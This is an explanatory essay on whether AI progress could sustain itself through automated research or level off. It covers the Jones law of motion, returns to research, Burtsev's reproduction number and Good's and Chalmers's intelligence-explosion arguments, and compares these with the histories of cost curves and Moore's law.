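# Whether progress in software and AI sustains itself or levels off

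## What it means for progress to sustain itself or to plateau

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to help build the next ones. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Such loops are common in technology. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design better computers. People disagree about how strong the AI loop is. A strong enough loop would keep progress speeding up even if nobody hired another researcher or bought another chip. If the loop is weak or blocked, AI would head for a plateau, a lasting fall in the rate of progress, once companies stopped adding people and chips. The same question arises for software generally, because much of AI progress consists of better software.

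### Where AI capability comes from

An AI system's capability is what it can do, and researchers measure it by scores across many tasks. Developers produce it from three ingredients. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Algorithms are the model's design, the training procedure and the code that runs both on the chips. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, program code and practice problems with checkable answers. Developers also need a great deal of research compute, which they use for experiments rather than for the final training run of a released model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

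Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years.

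Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with three times the compute and three times the efficiency has nine times the effective compute, so its new model should be about as good as one trained by the old methods with nine times the compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that, across the industry, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these increase effective compute 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Spending on hardware could stop growing, which would slow the growth of effective compute.

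The multiplication assumes, for convenience, that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and large models. But the economists Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that efficiency in the first stage of training grew about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues also treat data as a separate input, though they report the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. If he is right, some of the gains credited to better methods came from better training data.

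### Four kinds of growth

Talk of "exponential" or "recursive" progress often runs together four different things. The table follows an invented measure of efficiency that starts at 1.

| Kind of growth | People and chips | Illustrative path |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth bought with more inputs | grow every year | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Growth that persists with inputs fixed | fixed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
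| Self-sustaining acceleration | fixed | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 |
| Intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense | fixed | doubles after two years, again after one, again after six months, and passes every finite number by the end of year four |

AI's progress so far has come mostly from increasing inputs. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, but staff at the leading companies also grew two- to threefold and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Because these inputs were growing too, the steady gains in efficiency don't show what would happen if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

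Even if progress plateaued, the same researchers with the same chips would keep finding improvements, and efficiency would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If efficiency rises from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50, then 33, then 25, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out". The growth rate could also stay constant with fixed inputs, but they describe this as a knife-edge, since whatever makes discoveries harder would have to exactly balance whatever makes them easier.

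Self-sustaining acceleration is progress whose growth rate rises while outside inputs such as human labour and chips stay fixed. It requires the elasticity of new improvements with respect to efficiency to be above one, meaning that a one per cent rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than one per cent. The acceleration need not last. AI might be good at improving one part of the training process but useless at improving another, in which case progress would speed up until the unimproved part limited it.

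Full automation of AI research is not necessarily enough for progress to accelerate, although people often assume it is. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. Research could meet this definition without each round of work making the next one faster.

They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call such a path hyperbolic. It reaches infinity at a particular date, whereas the path 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 accelerates forever but stays finite at every step. The last row of the table follows a 1996 sketch by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Computing speed doubles every two years of work, but computers do the work, so each doubling halves the calendar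 time to the next. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years. Physics rules out an actual infinity, as Chalmers grants, so the strict sense can describe growth only until some limit takes hold. Chalmers uses the phrase more loosely, for any runaway in which machines design better machines, and many disputes about whether an "explosion" is plausible are partly about which sense the speaker means.

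### Three kinds of levelling off

A hard ceiling is a level that no amount of further effort can pass. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 per cent efficiency, engineers can at most double that efficiency. Progress towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential or even hyperbolic growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. The population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100.

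Progress can also slow without reaching a ceiling, because each gain is harder to achieve than the last. Whether diminishing returns lead to a ceiling depends on how quickly they diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. If the gains were instead 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, and so on (10 per cent divided by the number of the generation), capability would grow without limit, though it would take more than 600 generations to double.

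Progress can also be halted from outside. Chalmers calls the causes of such halts "defeaters" and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. In these cases, people or machines could build something better but do not. A government ban would be a defeater, as would local opposition that stops a company from building a data centre. Such a halt doesn't change what is technically possible, so progress can resume once the obstacle is gone. Chalmers admits that the category has a blurry boundary, since a shortage of resources could be placed inside or outside it.

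### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea that machine intelligence might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. With the steps written out, the argument runs:

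1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine will be better than any human at designing machines, and can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 4 produce a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but they don't determine how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the sequence satisfies all four steps but always stays less than 22 per cent above its starting point. Good left out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

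Chalmers saw the gap and called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. His main evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad finds this evidence weak because it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

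Thorstad compares the search for new ideas to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. A better angler does not restock the pond, so handing research to machines would not stop ideas from getting harder to find.

That seems right, but it does not settle the matter, because more capable AI also supplies more research effort. A company can run many copies of it at high speed, so effort might grow faster than difficulty does. Thorstad acknowledges that several models by people sympathetic to an explosion already include diminishing returns. How large these two opposing effects are is an empirical question. Researchers measure one of them with a number called the returns to research, or r, which is how many times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

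### Two yardsticks for capability

Whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers noted that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Single benchmarks, or standard tests, are little help in measuring progress over long periods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows improvement.

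Their remedy became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks by estimating, all at once, a capability for every model and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. Because models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In symbols, for a model of capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and slope *α*,

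expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The scale has no maximum, and a single value means nothing until one compares it with another.

The other yardstick is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and METR notes that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times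 faster than people. The minutes are also those of skilled people who are new to the project, and experts who know it may need far less time. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the ECI can draw on many more benchmarks than the time horizon can, but its scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI says that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Models gaining 5 points a year would therefore trace a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential on a time-horizon chart. Neither shape is the true one, so "acceleration" is best read as a curve getting steeper on a named scale.

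Both yardsticks also reduce many abilities to one number. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. A feedback loop could accelerate narrow capabilities, in work that a computer can check automatically, and do much less for broad ones.

### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could do work that human experts had tried and failed to do. Genewein and colleagues list examples. OpenAI's systems had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They had also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them written out in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed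 and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. METR had been warning since May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. AI ability still varied by task, and METR expected time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

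## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists use a standard equation to weigh extra research effort against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to individual technologies such as computer hardware, crops and medicines.

### The Jones law of motion

The equation is

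growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the technology, and its growth rate is its percentage increase per year. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. *θ* (theta) is a constant for how productive research in the field is. It affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates.

*β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it by about 29 per cent, and if β is 0, progress never gets harder.

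*λ* (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, though, which pushes λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation for any path of effort. If effort stays fixed, the solution is

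A^β = A₀^β + β · θ · E^λ · t

where *A₀* is the starting efficiency and *t* is time. The right-hand side rises by the same amount every year, so efficiency never stops growing. Its growth rate, however, falls towards zero. With β at 1, efficiency might go 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With β at 0.5 it might go 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, where the yearly gains get larger but the percentage gain still drops from 300 to 125, then 78, then 56. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

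Steady growth in efficiency therefore needs rising effort, because the boost from rising effort has to cancel the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Cumulative effort ends up growing at the same rate as yearly effort, so efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles.

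### Letting effort rise with efficiency

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, includes a toy model in which AI systems do the research. It starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress fades because each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes one system two months, the second takes two systems three months, and the third takes four systems four and a half months.

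If the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems can write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and all of them together take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and fades if it needs more.

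The Jones law gives the same answer. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* supposes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *c*. More efficient software gets more research out of each chip, so E = c · A. Putting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, whereas if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. In this model, if progress accelerates, efficiency also reaches infinity at a definite date, which is what "intelligence explosion" means in the strict sense.

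If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All later doublings included | 41 months | no end | no end |

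If r is 2, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under 40 months, and the infinitely many doublings after that take little more than one month in total. Efficiency rises only about fourfold over the same period if r is 0.5.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If r is still 2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the last, and the series adds up to about 75 months.

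Progress that fades can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet AI software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. A company could therefore see very fast progress just after automating its research, even if the loop were too weak to sustain it.

The argument depends heavily on the step E = c · A, where *A* is the amount of research that a given amount of computation yields. *A* and algorithmic efficiency need not rise together, because *A* concerns the computation needed to run AI, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the computation needed to train it. The step also assumes that thinking alone drives progress, but experiments need chips too. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the loop if better software does little to reduce the computation needed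 for experiments.

### Loops as chains of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues allow for a weaker connection between efficiency and research effort. They draw AI development as a diagram with arrows from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one per cent.

In their baseline model, two loops lead from algorithmic efficiency back to itself. One is the effect already in the Jones law, where the level of efficiency makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI increases the flow of new improvements. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of the loops gives the total elasticity.

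Suppose, for illustration, that a one per cent rise in efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent and also raises capability by 2 per cent, and that each one per cent of capability raises the flow by 0.2 per cent. The core loop then contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which added to the direct 0.5 gives a total of 0.9. Improvements arrive faster than before, but their flow grows more slowly than efficiency, so efficiency's growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. At a total of exactly 1, growth is exponential.

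They also rearrange the condition into a form that contains r:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The threshold of r = 1 is thus a special case, in which the other two terms multiply to 1. If people and experiments still matter so much that one per cent more efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, r must exceed 2. Arguments about whether r is above 1 therefore settle less than they seem to while AI does only part of the research. (The economists' rough calibration for 2026 puts the whole product below 1, though rising.)

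Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. In an extension of the model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training AI from the efficiency of running it. Suppose each has a total elasticity of 0.8 with respect to itself, so either would fade alone, and a one per cent rise in either also raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.25 per cent. When both rise by one per cent, each flow rises by 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 per cent, so progress in both accelerates.

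*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any network of research fields, including loops in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, so it can accelerate even when the software loop is too weak on its own. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years.

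### Capabilities that feed back and capabilities that do not

The core loop includes only narrow capabilities, the ones that help improve algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' diagram, an arrow leads from these capabilities back to algorithmic improvements. Better algorithms also improve broad capabilities, which matter to the economy, but no arrow leads back from those, so the condition for acceleration in efficiency does not depend on them.

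Efficiency and narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad capabilities slow down. Growth in broad capabilities depends on the pass-through, meaning how much a one per cent rise in efficiency adds to them, and on whether the pass-through shrinks as efficiency rises. Suppose each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15 per cent but cuts the pass-through by 19 per cent. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 7 per cent with every doubling, even though efficiency is growing faster.

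The pass-through could shrink if broad abilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. The economists find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. AI could surpass human researchers at tuning algorithms well before it surpasses people at practical work where good data is scarce.

Some evidence points the other way. On the ECI, capability has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. The economists take this as a sign that the pass-through to overall capability is roughly steady. But benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with scorable answers, so this trend is better evidence about narrow capabilities than broad ones.

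Narrow and broad acceleration are also harder to separate in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, which themselves affect the economy. Narrow work could also have broader benefits. For example, an AI system used to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

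### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity that a small step up in capability would bring if none of it were lost. *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next AI system. The rest is lost, for instance when human reviewers can't keep up or a good idea is never used in a training run. *σ* (sigma) is how much harder the same step makes further progress. For example, a step might have a potential productivity gain of 10 per cent and make further progress 8 per cent harder. If half of the gain reaches the next system, R is 5/8 and the benefit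 fades over successive rounds. If 90 per cent does, R is 9/8 and the benefit grows.

This is close to the Jones condition. If efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI does all the research and there are no losses, then *a* is λ, *σ* is β, and R is r. Burtsev's model adds losses and a delay between an improvement and its effect on research.

One of his results is that rapid progress and self-amplification can occur separately. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes progress faster, but in his basic model it speeds up the feedback and the hardening in the same proportion, so R stays the same. AI could therefore advance very quickly with R well below 1. When R is just above 1, amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. The slope of a capability chart is therefore weak evidence for or against a runaway.

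The delay limits the speed of amplification. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce better research, a small lead can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers are working. The 41-month series above includes no delay. With a fixed delay, efficiency could keep accelerating but could never become infinite by a definite date.

Burtsev also simulates several strengths of feedback. His scale ends at the limit of what current methods can achieve. He sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence, at 50 per cent of that limit and the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80 per cent. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

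| Scenario | Peak R | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different regimes. The 24-year baseline, which he took from expert surveys, also looks long given what AI could already do by late 2026. The differences between the rows are more useful, and they show that feedback can matter a great deal without being self-sustaining. In the smooth-scaling row, feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years even though R never comes near 1.

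In every scenario with feedback, R drops towards zero as AI nears the limit of current methods, because the difficulty of further progress grows without bound while the gain from feedback stays limited. A new kind of model could raise that limit and push R above 1 again, so progress could come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

R can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it, if improvements spread between them. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three developers that share their advances freely go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the open developers put in a fifth less effort. The comparison favours openness by assumption, because he chose the strength of sharing himself. Still, it shows that measuring each company's loop separately could miss an acceleration across the industry.

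### Why steady growth needs an exact balance

In the Jones law, exponential growth requires exact parameter values unless inputs also grow exponentially. If effort is fixed, β must be exactly 0. The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has this property, and Jones objected that the number of researchers had increased enormously over the twentieth century without any rise in economic growth. If effort rises with efficiency, λ must equal β exactly, and nothing in the model makes them equal.

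When r is close to 1, growth can look exponential for years. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, as before, the next two doublings take 11.3 and 10.6 months if r is 1.1, and 13 and 14 months if r is 0.9. Efficiency measurements are noisy, so it would be hard to tell these cases apart after three doublings. The eleventh doubling takes about 6 months in the first case and about 26 months in the second.

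Governments could keep progress roughly exponential for a long time, even though nothing in the model keeps it balanced between speeding up and fading. Forethought suggests that they might put up barriers when AI progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as they tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Whether r stays constant

The Jones law treats β and λ as constants, so r never changes. Forethought gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If research problems vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude, and each solution raises efficiency by some percentage, then every doubling of cumulative work should produce the same number of doublings in efficiency. In many industries, costs similarly fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But these learning curves relate cost to units produced, while the Jones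 law relates efficiency to research. Forethought concedes that the pattern could be an artefact.

Direct evidence for the law is limited. Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the productivity of the US economy and could not rule out that research effort had no effect. They did find an effect in Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed records. The p-value was 0.004, meaning that a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance about four times in a thousand if effort had no effect. But the direction of cause is unclear even there, since developers may work harder when progress comes easily. It seems fair to treat the law as a reasonable summary of past research, but to be wary of applying it under very different conditions.

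Some economists reject its account of why research has slowed. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival family of models in which constant effort on any one product improves it exponentially and indefinitely. In these models, more researchers have not sped up growth because a larger population invents more products and spreads its researchers across them. The history of whole economies fits both accounts.

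Trammell thinks that harder ideas explain most of the slowdown, and he found a problem with nearly all the rival models. They imply that a country could produce unlimited output in almost no time by concentrating its researchers on a rapidly shrinking range of products. The one exception he names, a model from 1998, avoids this by assuming that extra researchers on a single product add very little. In the extreme form of that model, each product has a maximum speed of improvement, however many researchers work on it. If AI software had such a limit, automated research on a fixed stock of chips could produce at most exponential growth.

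Even if the Jones law is right for now, r has to fall eventually. There is presumably a limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do, and at that limit r is 0 because more research doesn't help. Suppose r starts at 2, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, and β then rises by 0.1 with every doubling of efficiency. The doubling time falls from 12 months to about 4, levels off around the seventh doubling, when r reaches 1, and is back to 12 months by the twelfth. By then efficiency has risen about 4,000-fold in just under seven years. If β rose by 0.25 each time instead, the doubling time would never fall below about 7 months, and it would be back to 12 months by the sixth doubling, after a 64-fold gain.

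So knowing that r is above 1 today doesn't help much in predicting how far an acceleration would go, which depends on how quickly r falls. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can automate AI research, since human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible. It also argues that the sooner AI can take over the research, the more likely r is to still be above 1 when it does, because people will have used up less of the easier progress.

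## How earlier technologies compounded or levelled off

The Jones law leaves open how quickly ideas get harder to find in a given field and whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate. There are decades of records on both for older technologies.

### Steady falls in cost

Under Wright's law, also called the learning curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936. Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year. If production stops growing, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, but they keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

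Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, solar panels and memory chips. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law was narrowly the most accurate.

The result was close because production of nearly every technology had grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows 30 per cent a year and costs fall 10 per cent a year, production doubles every 2.6 years and costs fall 24 per cent with each doubling, so both laws fit perfectly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight edge, and that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too. These records are therefore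 of little use for predicting what would happen if production levelled off.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at how long trends of falling costs last. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. For the other 53 they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

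Rates of improvement varied widely. Transistor prices fell by about 39 per cent a year, solar panel prices by about 10 per cent and milk prices by about 2 per cent. Both samples probably lean towards successful technologies, since few people keep ten years of price records for a technology that fails. Even so, technologies that were already improving steadily usually kept improving for another decade or two.

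A learning curve can be part of a feedback loop in which lower prices raise sales, the extra production brings more learning, and that learning lowers prices again. If costs fall 24 per cent with each doubling of production, this loop accelerates by itself only if a one per cent price cut raises yearly sales by more than about 2.5 per cent. With a weaker response, progress stays exponential only if demand also grows for other reasons, such as rising incomes or new uses.

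### Steps, jumps and stacked S-curves

Performance often improves less smoothly than cost. In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found long periods with no improvement followed by sharp gains, rather than the single S-curve that each new technology was commonly believed to follow. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model based on this pattern, called Step And Wait, as an alternative to Moore's law and similar rules. If technologies do behave this way, a few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling, because a technology between gains looks the same as one that has finished improving.

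The research group AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for discontinuities, or sudden departures from the past trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Explosives, for example, had taken about a thousand years to go from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At least one such event occurred in 32 per cent of the trends, but Grace treats this as an upper bound because the group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

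A jump is a one-off gain, but jumps often coincided with accelerations. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the intensity of the brightest artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The two AI trends in the survey, chess performance and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

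When new technologies replace old ones, as lasers replaced older light sources, many short-lived improvements can add up to one long trend. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, describes the decades-long exponentials in computing as several S-curves laid on top of one another. If each new technology brings a tenfold gain over ten years and then stalls just as the next one takes over, overall performance rises tenfold every decade. The overall trend slows if successors arrive 10, 20 and then 40 years apart, and accelerates if the gaps shrink.

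When one approach levels off, there is no guarantee that a successor will arrive on time. On the figures Grace uses, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. But people can also mistake the limit of one approach for a limit on all of them. Physicists had thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. By 1988, a new class of ceramics could superconduct at about 125 kelvin.

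Grace also describes how the size of British warships grew along something close to a hyperbola, which pointed to arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched shortly before that date, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. Shipbuilders could apparently have kept building huge ships, but had little use for them.

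### How transistors kept improving

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. For much of that time, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4, twice as many fit in the same area. If they also cut the voltage and current by the same factor, each transistor uses half the power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. The smaller transistors also switch about 1.4 times as fast.

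This arrangement, known as Dennard scaling, depended on lowering the voltage each time. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, at around one volt engineers could not lower it much further without greatly increasing leakage, the current that flows when a transistor is meant to be off. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds a second limit, which is that the insulating layer controlling each transistor leaked heavily once it was thinner than seven atoms. With the voltage fixed, another generation of shrinking and faster switching would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had stopped rising by 2007.

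Manufacturers redesigned the insulating layer with new materials such as hafnium oxide, and transistors kept shrinking. Because manufacturers could no longer make a single processor much faster, they also put several on each chip. Clock speed levelled off, but computing per dollar kept growing exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has grown 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a period that includes the end of Dennard scaling. This growth helped most with work that many processors could share, including training AI models.

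Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

### What Moore's law cost

Transistor numbers grew steadily, but the effort behind that growth rose greatly. According to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, doubling chip density in the usual two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measure the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. The 2017 working-paper version reports rises of between 8- and 26-fold, depending on which companies' research is counted, and about 350-fold if only Intel's is counted. The price of a chip factory also rose, doubling about every four years according to a rule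 of thumb that *The real cost of sequencing* calls Rock's law.

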